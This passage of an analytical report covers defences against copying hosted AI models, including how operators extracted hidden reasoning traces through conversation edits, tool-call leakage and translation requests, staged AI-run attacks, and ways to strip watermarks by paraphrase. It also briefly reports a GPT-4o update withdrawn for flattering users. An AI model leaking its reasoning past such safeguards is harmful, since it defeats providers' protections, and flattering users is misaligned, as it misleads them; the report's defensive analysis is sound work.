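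Both companies used these results to justify hiding their models' reasoning, which they also have commercial reasons to do. Still, the results consistently show that models learn less from summaries than from the full reasoning, though they learn quite a lot from either. Researchers have also rebuilt useful training material from answers and summaries alone.

### Stopping customers from extracting hidden traces

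Hiding a model's reasoning does not prevent copying if customers can get the model to repeat it. According to OpenAI, the operators behind the extraction campaign it disclosed in September moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and had a model write it out in readable form, without breaking the company's encryption or entering its databases.

OpenAI has since added defences at several points. It trains its models to refuse requests for their reasoning, using past successful attacks as examples. One classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) checks requests for attempts to extract reasoning, and another checks the model's outputs. The second also checks the values the model passes to outside tools, because a customer could otherwise have the model copy its reasoning into a tool call and read it there. With GPT-6.2, the API ties each piece of reasoning to the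 conversation that produced it. If someone changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed. Older, less protected models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones.

OpenAI measured the effect by using six AI models as attackers. The models could change tactics in response to the target's replies but had access only to what an outside customer would see.

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, launch defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
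|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behind an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning behind the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

These are average success rates from OpenAI's own tests. The model and the defences both changed between the two columns, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI has begun applying some of the improved defences to GPT-6 Astra as well.

If the roughly 16,000 attempts made on 24 and 25 July in the campaign disclosed in September had succeeded as often as those in the tests, about 8,600 traces would have got past the older defences and 32 past the newer ones. An operator would now need some 500,000 attempts to collect 1,000 traces, the number Muennighoff and colleagues used, and each attempt would give OpenAI another chance to notice. The comparison is rough because the July prompts were not the attacks used in the tests, and a future operator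 may find a better attack.

Anthropic measured how much data attackers took from its service rather than how often staged attacks succeeded. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, the company reports that distillers harvested around 90 to 99% less data, though it describes the evidence as early. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the measure more exactly, as the number of "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". This measure excludes ordinary answers, which a student model can also learn from.

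日本時事新聞 adds that the estimate covers only extraction on Anthropic's own platform. This matters because the resellers in the February campaigns also reached Claude through other companies' clouds. The estimate can also miss extraction that Anthropic never recognised.

A 99% cut may still leave enough to train on. It would reduce the 28.8 million exchanges of the Alibaba-linked operation to 288,000, nearly twice as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. This calculation counts exchanges rather than reasoning tokens, but it shows why a provider can't judge from a percentage alone what a copier can still build.

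Anthropic's defences resemble OpenAI's. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the history of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5, and older models can't read newer models' reasoning. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning it produced. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning, including requests to translate it into another language. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

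### The cost to other customers

These restrictions also affect people who aren't copying anything. Developers often edit a conversation as it grows by replacing old messages with a summary, cutting long tool results or changing the instructions halfway through. With OpenAI's new models, such an edit makes the API drop the later reasoning. The model then has to reason again, which takes more tokens, money and time and can produce a worse answer. OpenAI advises developers to leave the history unchanged and add new material at the end. It also offers a function that shortens a conversation without losing the reasoning.

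Anthropic acknowledges that some developers had to rework their software and that its classifier sometimes blocks legitimate requests, for which it still charges. It says this happens to fewer than 0.1% of them. At a rate just under that limit, a service with a million legitimate requests a day would wrongly block almost 1,000 of them. 日本時事新聞 points out that OpenAI's November document gives no comparable figure, so outsiders can't judge how many legitimate requests were blocked to reach its 0.2%.

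Hiding a model's reasoning has drawbacks even when the classifier works correctly. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to follow what an AI agent is doing. A trace isn't always reliable, but it often shows the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, and without it a faulty process may run longer before anyone stops it. A summary keeps some of that evidence, but the customer must trust the provider to have included the important part.

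OpenAI's revised usage policies, in force since 20 November, forbid customers to use its models or their outputs to build a replacement for them. The ban also covers grading answers, selecting training data, and work done on someone else's behalf. Anyone who wants to resell direct access needs approval first. The insurer might well break such a rule with its small claims model, which it built to do the hosted model's job. The provider would then have grounds to close the account or perhaps to sue, but the saved answers would still work as training data.

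Blocking distillers also costs the provider revenue, because they are paying customers. Anthropic told customers and competitors that it had given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic. A provider earns more in the short run by leaving distillers alone, but Anthropic warned that if other developers do so, attackers can turn to a less protected model. A former customer could make the same substitution, getting much of the same training material from another teacher model after losing access to the first.

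### Altering answers so that they teach less

A provider that hides all its reasoning still has to return answers, which can be used to train a copy. In Nie and colleagues' maths experiment, student models recovered nearly all of their teacher's gain from written solutions. Some researchers have therefore tried to change the text a model returns so that it is still useful to readers but makes poor training material.

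Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed one such method, antidistillation sampling, in 2025. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Antidistillation sampling shifts those probabilities towards tokens that would damage a student trained on them. If x is the text so far and v a possible next token, the model picks v with probability

P(v) = exp[ log p(v | x) ÷ τ + λΔ(v | x) ] ÷ Z

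Here p(v | x) is the probability the teacher gives to v. The temperature τ controls how far the choice strays from the most likely tokens, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The protection comes from Δ(v | x), which estimates how much v would harm a student, and λ sets the weight of that estimate. When λ is zero, the rule is ordinary sampling.

The provider doesn't know which model a copier will train, so it estimates the harm with a stand-in, called the proxy student. Let θ be the proxy's weights and g the direction in which changing them most quickly raises its errors on a set of test problems. The provider works out g in advance, then makes a slightly damaged version of the proxy by moving its weights a small distance ε in that direction. The harm estimate compares the two versions:

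Δ(v | x) = [ log q(v | x; θ + εg) − log q(v | x; θ) ] ÷ ε

where q is the probability that the proxy gives to v. If the damaged proxy finds v more likely than the original does, Δ is positive. This works because training on v moves a student's weights in the direction that makes v more likely. When that direction overlaps with g, the same training step also makes the student worse at the test problems.

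Suppose the insurer's hosted model gives "approve" a probability of 0.6 and "refer" 0.4, with τ at 1. If Δ is 0 for "approve" and 5 for "refer", a λ of 0.1 raises the probability of "refer" to 0.52, so the insurer would get the model's second choice more often than its first. Changing a few words in a long reasoning trace may do the reader little harm, but changing a one-word decision can make it wrong. A larger λ gives more protection but causes more of these mistakes. The proxy must also do two extra calculations for every token.

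Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, use a language model to rewrite the teacher's answer before it reaches the customer. The model follows an instruction that the researchers optimised to make the text less useful for training, and the rewriting can also plant a signature for the provider to look for in a suspected copy. The provider has to generate each answer roughly twice, but doesn't have to adjust the probability of every token. Whichever method it uses, the provider has to avoid obvious oddities, because they could lead a copier to look for another teacher and an honest customer to doubt the answers.

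Liu and colleagues tested both methods, along with DOGe, which adjusts a model's final layer to make its outputs worse for training. They trained students on either clean or altered answers to the same questions and compared their average accuracy on six tests of knowledge, common sense and school maths. SODA, the third copying method in the table, gives the student pairs of answers and trains it to prefer the teacher's to its own.

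| Copying method | Accuracy with clean answers | Change with antidistillation sampling | Change with DOGe | Change with trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| SODA | 57.7% | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the QEDKS student's score by 3.5 points, the only change larger than about a point. That student still scored 59.8%, more than the SeqKD student did with clean answers. The choice of copying method mattered more than any of the defences. Trace rewriting was the only defence that lowered all three scores, but each fell by less than a point. Liu and colleagues give no error ranges, so it is unclear whether such small differences are due to chance.

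The test may also understate how well these defences work. Ma and colleagues designed their defence for reasoning traces, but the teacher here was an ordinary chat model and most of the questions were everyday prompts. Someone copying a provider's mathematical reasoning would collect much longer texts, which leave more room for changes that harm the copy.

Liu and colleagues report no scores on the six tests for the untrained student or the teacher, in either the main results or the appendices, so nobody can calculate a retained share from their figures. Their tests with different numbers of queries suggest that the students may have learned very little to begin with. Those tests used a pair of Llama models, and the student had already received general training as an assistant.

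| Copying method | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| SODA | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% |
| QEDKS | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% |

A hundred times more answers made almost no difference to the SeqKD student's accuracy. With 10,000 queries, its writing also became badly repetitive, with repeats making up 46% of its four-word sequences, up from 12%. Model Leeching, which keeps only the bare answers from the teacher's text, lost more than five points. If the untrained Llama student would also have scored about 60%, copying added nothing that these tests could measure. The same could be true of the Qwen students in the defence tests, in which case the defences had little to prevent. A better benchmark would test a skill that the student lacks, as competition maths did for the base models in the R1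 comparison.

Even so, the uneven results suggest that simpler evaluations can mislead. Antidistillation sampling would look useful if tested only with QEDKS, but slightly harmful to the provider if tested only with SODA. DistillGuard, a benchmark that Jiang published earlier in 2026, uses one fixed procedure for training the student when it compares defences that change a model's output. Kurmanji and colleagues argued in a June 2026 position paper that researchers should evaluate attacks and defences together, and should separate the choice of queries from training on a fixed set of answers. That seems right, because a copier chooses both the queries and the training method, and can change either after noticing a defence.

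### Marking answers to recognise a copy

A marked answer carries a statistical pattern that the provider can test for. In one common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a favoured quarter of the vocabulary, and the model raises the scores of those tokens before choosing the next one. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens, which should make up about 25% of unmarked text and more of marked text. A student model trained on enough marked answers may acquire the same preference. Researchers call this radioactivity, and the provider can test for it by querying the suspected copy.

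None of this reduces what the former customer can do. At best, it gives the provider evidence for a lawsuit or a ban, so a mark is useful only if it survives training and rarely misidentifies a model as a copy.

The three marking schemes in Liu and colleagues' benchmark mostly failed to detect copying reliably. The radioactivity test produces a p-value, the probability of finding so many favoured tokens in a model that never saw a mark, and a small value is evidence of copying. For SeqKD students, the value was 0.36 after unmarked answers and 0.32 after marked ones, neither of which is evidence of copying. For QEDKS students, it was about 0.00000003 in both cases, so the test would have flagged the student trained on unmarked answers as strongly as the one trained on marked answers. The second scheme, antidistillation fingerprinting, gave a score of zero for two of the three copying methods.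 The third, GINSEW, produced only tiny signals throughout.

DuFFin, another tool in the benchmark, requires no mark. It asks the provider's model and the suspected copy the same 508 multiple-choice questions and measures how often their answers agree. The three students agreed with their teacher on 25%, 25% and 47% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a control that was not copied from the teacher, agreed on 71%. It may have been a harsh choice of control because it comes from the same developer as the teacher, but two models from other families or generations also outscored all or most of the students. Given a random pair of one student and one control, DuFFin would have correctly identified the student only a sixth of the time.

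A copier can also try to remove a mark by rewriting the answers before training on them. Liu and colleagues did this with a paraphrasing model and by translating the answers into French and back. Neither method was needed against the radioactivity scheme in this experiment, because the detector had not found the mark even in the student trained on the original answers, where the p-value was 0.31. Translation raised the p-value to 0.80, close to the 0.90 of a student trained without marked answers, but cut the student's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6%. Paraphrasing raised the p-value to 0.53 and lowered accuracy by only two points.

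## What happened when access to hosted models was withdrawn

Someone who prepares in time can keep much of a hosted model's skill, but most people who lose access seem to have prepared nothing. They lose the model's exact behaviour, which means the same answers to the same prompts, in the same style and with the same mistakes. They also lose its general capability, such as writing code or sorting claims, though another model may supply that about as well. For example, an insurer that used the model to sort claims might move to another provider's model within a week and sort them just as accurately. But some borderline claims would get a different answer, and nobody could rerun the old model to find out why it had approved the earlier ones.

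### Codex and the papers that relied on it

Codex was a family of OpenAI models that wrote computer code. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut them down three days later, according to its *Deprecations* list. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, a blog post from that week, counted 96 papers on a single preprint server that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, which is probably an undercount of the research involving Codex. A researcher who repeats one of those experiments on a newer model and gets a different result can't tell whether the paper was wrong or the models differ.

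OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 as the replacement, but AI Snake Oil judged it worse than Codex in some settings. Codex users therefore lost the model's exact behaviour and, for a while, probably some general capability too. OpenAI now recommends GPT-4o, which came out 14 months after the Codex shutdown, but it is about to shut that model down too.

After criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access to Codex for a limited time. It didn't explain who counted as a researcher or how long the access would last. OpenAI's list of model shutdowns includes a second date, 4 January 2024, for the main Codex model, code-davinci-002, so approved researchers may have kept access for about nine more months.

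OpenAI has since lengthened its notice periods. It now promises at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, while preview models may get as little as two weeks. It makes an exception for safety or compliance concerns. Six months' notice is enough to finish a study, but it doesn't help someone who wants to check its results five years later.

Customers can also lose what they have built on a hosted model. When a company fine-tunes an OpenAI model through the API, the new weights stay on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI shuts them down together with the model they came from. It scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to end on 23 October 2026. Customers still have their training examples, but OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027, so they will need another company's model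 to train.

The home-care scheduling company in Wang's study is better prepared to lose access. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5.4-nano on 1 April 2027, but the company already has its own trained copy.

Some saved results also become less useful once the model is gone. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and software finds similar texts by comparing their embeddings. Embeddings from different models can't be compared. A reader commenting on the Codex post pointed out that a forced change of model could mean processing every stored text again, even if the old model was good enough. OpenAI retired its first embedding models in January 2024. Anyone who had saved embeddings from those models could still compare the old texts with one another, but couldn't add new ones.

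### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT, returns and leaves again

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days OpenAI restored the model as an option for paying customers, and its final retirement has taken much longer.

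| Access ended | What ended | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, restored within days | None |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 15 days |
| 17 February 2026 | API version that followed ChatGPT's updates | 91 days |
| 23 October 2026 | Original fixed version from May 2024, API | 184 days |
| 14 January 2027 (planned) | Later fixed versions, API | 92 days |

Business customers could also use GPT-4o in their custom assistants until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The notice for January 2027 appears to fall short of the six months that OpenAI promises for generally available models. A thread on OpenAI's community forum contains this complaint.

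Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 13% of the posts described relying on GPT-4o for work and 27% described emotional attachment to it, with some describing both. One user who had treated the model as a creative partner called its removal "a huge blow to business". Others had spent a lot of time learning which prompts worked and had built their routines around the results. The posts are weak evidence about the average user because they came from only 381 accounts, and Lai did not exclude accounts run by organisations or software.

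When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) reported that by January 2026 only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day. Fortune (2026) estimated this at roughly 100,000 people. OpenAI argued that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 offered what GPT-4o's users had asked for, including controls for warmth and better support for creative work. The remaining users disagreed, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with the old model.

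OpenAI presented users' lower emotional reliance on GPT-5 as an improvement over its predecessor, GPT-4o. GPT-5's greater ability therefore didn't help people who had used GPT-4o as a companion, because OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 worse at that role. For most other tasks, GPT-5 was probably an adequate substitute or better.

Some of the loss may also have been in the users' perception. *#keep4o* posts described the newer models as cold and robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such claims and found that empathy was not what had changed. It suggests reading the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a reasoned judgement of lost capability. That reading seems too simple for the users whose work depended on the model. A model's style can also matter to someone even if its empathy score is the same.

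### Trying to get the old model back

Users who wanted GPT-4o back could still reach it through the API, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in August 2025. Anyone willing to pay per request could connect a separate chat program to the model and paste in their old instructions and conversations.

This didn't fully recreate what they had used in ChatGPT. OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o while it was in service, and in April 2025 it withdrew one update because the model had begun to flatter users too much. Four days after removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI also removed the API version that had tracked these changes. Wu points out that the newest fixed version OpenAI released dates from 20 November 2024. After business customers lost GPT-4o in their custom assistants in April 2026, people outside OpenAI had no ordinary way to run the model as it was in 2025.

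Even before the retirement, users who selected GPT-4o didn't always get it. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Users could then lose GPT-4o's behaviour while the screen still showed its name.

OpenAI kept users' old conversations but had newer models continue them. Some users of Soulmate, a companion app, had faced a similar problem when it closed. According to Lai, an earlier study by Banks found that some tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service, while others felt that it had died with the app. Old conversations give a new model many examples of the old model's style to imitate. Nobody seems to have measured how closely new models match it, and former users, who are the best judges, can no longer talk to the old model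 to compare.

Wu's own research, like the Codex papers, depends on a hosted model. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts and used GPT-4o mini to sort them by theme, reason and demand. OpenAI will shut that model down on 14 January 2027, after which nobody will be able to repeat the sorting exactly through the ordinary API.

### Cutting off customers by country or owner

Retiring a model affects everyone who uses it. Providers have also cut off particular customers, most of whom seem to have found another supplier quickly.

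In June 2024, OpenAI told developers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau that they would lose access to its API in less than two weeks. ChatGPT had never been available in China, but developers there had used the API to build products on the same models. Chinese competitors responded almost at once. Alibaba's cloud business offered 22 million free tokens and help switching, as reported in *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap* (Dou, 2024). According to TechNode (2024), Baidu promised customers as many extra tokens as they had used at OpenAI, but charged for further training and for adjusting prompts.

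Those charges suggest how much effort recovery took. A developer can change where its software sends requests in minutes, but prompts that worked on one model may need rewriting for another. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that industry insiders expected most companies to suffer little, since they could use domestic models or buy OpenAI's through Microsoft. The newspaper had an obvious reason to play down the damage, and nobody seems to have published scores from before and after the change. Because of the Microsoft option, some customers may never have lost access to OpenAI's models.

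On 4 September 2025, Anthropic barred organisations more than half owned by companies from places where it doesn't sell, including China, regardless of where those organisations operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). Two months later, ByteDance removed Claude from the international version of its coding tool, Trae. According to GMT8 Press' *Byte and Tencent's AI programming tools have both removed the Claude model* (2025), Trae told its users that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 would give them the same high performance.

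The claim is plausible, although the company had a motive to make it after losing a supplier, because Trae already sold access to several models, including two from Anthropic's closest American rivals, OpenAI and Google. KrASIA's *ByteDance app drops Anthropic's Claude models* (2025) also linked the change to Anthropic's ownership rule. Anthropic's ban had moved the customers to other providers, so the general capability would have disappeared only if OpenAI and Google had adopted the same rule.

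The rule didn't stop every barred company from using Claude either. *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* (The Decoder, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Ant Financial were still reaching Anthropic's coding tool through cloud services, subsidiaries in Singapore or VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Other Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training. A ban like this makes access more expensive and less dependable, but a company that wants the model badly enough may still use it.

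Alibaba ended its own access to Claude Code because it no longer trusted Anthropic. It banned its employees from using the program after reports that it contained hidden code that could flag users in China. An Anthropic employee described the code as an experiment to combat account abuse.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A customer may also move its data before the provider acts. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and process huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft opened an inquiry and, on 25 September (Human Rights Watch, 2025), disabled specific Israeli military subscriptions and services.

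Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud* reports that the unit had already moved the calls off Microsoft's servers before it lost access, and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. It moved them within days of the newspapers' investigation. Microsoft hadn't given the unit formal notice, but the newspapers' reporting had alerted it, and the company then needed several weeks to establish the facts.

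Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the inquiry had found evidence that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*. If Datamation's account is right, the unit kept all its stored calls. It lost the AI services on the accounts Microsoft closed, but neither report establishes whether it already had equivalents elsewhere. The evidence therefore shows that Microsoft stopped supplying the unit with certain services, but gives almost no indication of whether the surveillance became harder.

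The measure was also narrow. In a letter published on 10 October, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups urged Microsoft to suspend any further business that contributed to abuses by Israeli government bodies.

### The American order of June 2026

Accounts differ on who lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the US government ordered Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reports that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone outside the United States. But Anthropic said it had disabled them for all customers, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* gives the same account. The order concerned nationality, which a shared cloud service cannot easily check, and many foreign nationals are in the United States.

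Anthropic could restore access after 19 days because it still had the weights. OpenAI also still had the weights when it restored GPT-4o and let researchers back into Codex. A provider can reopen a retired model as long as it keeps the weights and has machines to run them on. OpenAI lets some developers rent dedicated capacity for a model after its public shutdown date, so a customer with enough money may keep even the exact behaviour of a retired model.

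Customers may still lack confidence in a hosted model after access is restored. Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, responded to the shutdown by proposing that Anthropic establish itself in the European Union. Fortune (2026) expected the order to encourage the use of open models, including Chinese ones, because users can run them on their own machines. If customers switch for that reason, a similar order in the future will affect fewer of them.

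### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Most accounts of these cases come from companies and news reports, and do not measure what users could do before and after losing access. Italy's ban on ChatGPT is an exception. The country's data protection authority blocked the service on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and allowed it back in late April. Economists could compare Italian programmers with those in neighbouring countries because GitHub, a site where developers store code, publicly records much of their activity.

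The comparison subtracts the change abroad from the change in Italy:

effect of the ban = (Italy after − Italy before) − (neighbours after − neighbours before)

Anything that affected all the countries alike, such as the approach of Easter, cancels out. The method assumes that Italian activity would otherwise have changed by the same amount as activity elsewhere.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 GitHub users and found that after Italy banned ChatGPT, Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. They measured output by releases, which are finished versions of software that others can download. On a typical day, only 2.4% of the users with a listed employer or other organisation published a release, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of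 the same users' activity showed no clear change.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They collected data on more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. The table gives the share of users who did each activity on an average day, and the change in percentage points that the ban caused in Italy.

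| Users | Produced any output | Change | Closed an issue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.1% | +0.6 | 1.4% | −0.45 |
| Less experienced | 23.4% | +1.9 | 0.9% | −0.2 |
| More experienced | 22.9% | −0.8 | 2.0% | −0.8 |

An issue is a reported fault or a requested change, and closing one usually means somebody has dealt with it. The fall in closed issues among all users is statistically significant. The evidence is weaker for the rise in output among less experienced users and the fall in closed issues among experienced ones, and the other changes could easily be due to chance. There is strong evidence, however, that project owners accepted more of the less experienced users' proposed changes during the ban.

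Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners did better without ChatGPT because it had been giving them faulty code and they couldn't spot the errors. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. They also concede that the chatbot may simply have distracted beginners.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached a different conclusion by following 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over a longer period, from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, measured by new projects, saved changes to code and proposed changes. Developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing and discussing other people's code rose by 9.6%. ChatGPT's productivity benefit was largest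 for less experienced developers, the group that had apparently done better without it in the other study.

Both findings could be true. A beginner might make fewer mistakes in the first days of a ban but miss the help over a month, and in the 2024 study the benefit to beginners shrank after two days. The studies also used different neighbours for comparison and measured output differently. The longer study is the better guide to the harm a withdrawal does, because software takes weeks to write and four days is very little time to see an effect.

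The 6.4% figure is an average over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a fifth of them used it regularly and nobody else was affected, the regular users' productivity would have fallen by 32%. The ban also left many substitutes in place. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Italian searches for VPNs and in the use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is. Bonabi and colleagues tested for such workarounds and concluded that they hardly affected the results. If that conclusion is wrong, a ban that people couldn't evade would have reduced productivity more.

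ChatGPT was also only four months old when the ban began. Programmers had had little time to become dependent on it, and it could do far less than the coding agents of 2026. A similar ban today would probably be more disruptive for programmers who had no other model to use.

### How soon a free substitute appears

Trae's users could use other companies' models from the first day, but a customer that no closed provider will serve has to wait until someone publishes the weights of a similarly capable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The estimate uses an index that combines many tests, and the score gap was about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

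This limits how long a withdrawal can deprive a user of a given level of capability. If L is the lag and a is the age of the model when its provider withdraws it, the wait is roughly

wait = L − a, or zero if a is larger than L

Free models match a leading model's general ability about four months after its release, so a user who lost access three months after release would wait only about one more month for a free model to match it. GPT-4o was 21 months old when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT, so free models had matched its general ability long before.

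The lag between open-weight and closed models depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities. On another Epoch test, of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. Withdrawing a closed model from an attacker could therefore matter for longer than the general figure suggests.

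Test scores may also overstate how well the substitutes perform. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models have tended to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores, especially for people who keep using them for new kinds of problems. But the practical gap may be narrowing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. By contrast, it says nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work.

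The user also needs hardware that can run the open model, or a cloud company willing to run it. The lag could grow, too. If open-weight developers have relied heavily on copying closed models, better barriers against copying would slow them down. Interconnects also expects the Chinese ones to run short of money, perhaps before the end of 2026, which would affect their models three to nine months later.

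Four months is a short wait for someone who wants to regain what they had, but a user refused by every closed provider stays about that far behind everyone else for as long as the ban lasts. That lag would hardly matter to the insurer, but it might matter a great deal to a company defending its network against attackers who have the newest models.

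## Recalling published weights and datasets

If the insurer had built its claims software on an open-weight model, no one could have cut off its access by closing an account. The publisher can take down the download page, but copies that other people have already downloaded will remain.

The insurer's retained share after such a deletion is 1, because its copy works as before. Deletion can affect only people who don't have the file yet, or who have it but aren't sure they may lawfully use it.

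### From one file to a family of models

The main site for sharing weights is Hugging Face, which hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026). People who download a model there often publish a copy or a modified version. Some post a mirror, which is an unchanged copy at another address. Others compress the model by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that conversions to 4-bit or 8-bit make up a large portion of model reuse on the site.

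Someone who fine-tunes a model can publish either a full set of new weights or an adapter, a small file of changes that works only with the original model. A merge combines the weights of several related parent models, for example by averaging them.

Others can repackage and redistribute a model without the original publisher's involvement, and many users never visit the publisher's page. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models, had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. DeepSeek, which trains its own models, had 9.6%.

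*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants in a tree spanning five generations. Thirteen of the model's 18 direct descendants were compressed versions, and only two of the 18 had descendants of their own. Some other lineages run to nearly 40 generations.

Language models tend to have deeper family trees than image models. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues found that over 96% of computer-vision models were one step from the original, compared with 55% of language models. For half of the models that had descendants, the descendants together had more downloads than the model itself. Deleting one of these models would leave the more popular part of its family online.

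A publisher who wanted to ask the owners of all derived models to delete them would have trouble finding those owners. *TensorDex* (2026) examined all 2,751,212 repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found that only 25.8% named a model family. Even among the most downloaded fifth, fewer than half did.

The weights can fill some of these gaps, because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. *modelDNA* reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model and compares the sample with samples from other models. It can also estimate the proportions in which a merge combined its parents. *Witness Overlap* (2026) works out which of two related models came from the other. It identified all 37 parent-child links correctly in a test on three families of language models, with every model compressed to 8 bits. A site like Hugging Face could use these methods to find descendants of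 a recalled model among its own files, but could not use them to find copies on private machines.

### Models that outlived their original page

Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 models on which others were based, and 1,612 of them (about 5%) had disappeared from Hugging Face. The most notable was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the company Runway removed in late August 2024 without a public explanation. Its removal broke 3,038 references from other models. Programs that fetched it from the old address stopped working until someone updated the address.

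Copies at new addresses were easy to find. In Longpre and colleagues' ranking of models created in the year from August 2024, "stable-diffusion-v1-5" and "stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive" came second and fifth. The original dates from 2022, so these are almost certainly re-uploads. Together they had 3.5% of downloads, compared with 2.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which came first.

Even if every copy of an original vanished, its descendants might be enough to rebuild it. Horwitz and colleagues point to a method that some of them had published in 2024. Suppose several people fine-tune the same weights W with adapters, then publish only the combined results. Each published set is

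Wᵢ = W + Mᵢ

where Mᵢ is the change made by adapter i. These changes have a simple structure (mathematicians say they have low rank), which W does not. The method starts with a guess at W, finds the simple change that best explains the difference between each Wᵢ and the guess, and subtracts it. The average of what remains is a better guess:

W ← (1 ÷ n) Σᵢ (Wᵢ − Mᵢ)

Repeating these steps with enough descendants recovers weights very close to the original, so a publisher who wanted to eliminate a model would also have to eliminate much of its family.

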